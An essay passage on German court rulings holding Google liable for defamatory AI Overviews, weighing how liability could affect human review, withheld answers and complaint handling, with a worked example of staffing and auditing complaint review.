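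This gives newspapers a reason to review AI summaries, but it gives Google very little reason to do so. An answer generated for one user may not count as published text of this kind. Even if it does, Google already labels its Overviews as AI. To remove the label, it would have to review each one, which would take tens of millions of people.

The Commission's first draft of a code of practice, published in December 2025, asked those relying on the exception to record who was responsible, how they organised the review and when somebody approved the text. These records can show that a person approved an article, but not whether they opened its sources. Grünecker points out that the final code isn't binding.

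Grünecker also argues that the code supports the Berlin court's view, because it doesn't treat AI providers as having written everything their models produce. That seems a weak argument about defamation, since rules on labelling a text don't have to settle who is liable if it accuses the wrong person of fraud. The Munich court found that the AI Act left existing rights to sue untouched.

### What companies have done, and what they might do

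So far there is very little evidence of how liability affects oversight, and most of it comes from the two German cases.

| Possible response | What has happened | What may happen |
|---|---|---|
| More review before publication | Google doesn't appear to have announced any because of the rulings | Little change, since neither court demanded it |
| More withheld answers | Google still showed an Overview in the Munich case, with different text | Fewer answers about businesses that are easy to confuse |
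| Faster complaint handling | Google refused to act for the Aachen doctor three months after the Munich judgment | More staff or software to compare disputed answers with sources |
| Nominal approval | No documented case in AI search | Quick sign-offs to avoid a label or satisfy a court |

Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search services will become cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses. Grünecker also warns of overly restrictive moderation. The rule for withholding answers in the previous section shows why this is plausible. If the risk of legal costs raises the ratio of harm to benefit from 20 to 200, the highest acceptable chance of a serious error falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. The law raises the harm without raising the benefit, because nobody is likely to sue over a good Overview that never appeared.

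Some of the lost answers would be valuable. A person who searches for a company's name and "scam" may be about to send money to a real fraudster. The fraudster can complain too, and Google may find it cheaper to remove an accurate warning than to prove that it is true. Google would lose little by removing it, because the ordinary links would remain.

Careful complaint handling would avoid some of this, and Google could afford it. If the company received 10,000 complaints a day about damage to somebody's reputation, and each took half an hour to investigate, it would need 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Grünecker expects the duty to check complaints to matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview is. That seems right, because the duty is specific enough for a company to assign staff to it.

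The Aachen case shows that this hadn't happened everywhere by September, though one refusal is weak evidence of how Google handles complaints in general. Better evidence would be the median time from complaint to decision before and after the Munich judgment, and the share of complaints that Google accepted.

Those figures would also need a quality check. A company under pressure to answer quickly could have software propose a decision and pay a person to confirm it, and automation bias would make many of those confirmations worth little. An auditor could test for this by adding complaints with known answers to the queue, including some where the software's proposal is wrong, and counting how often reviewers overrule it.
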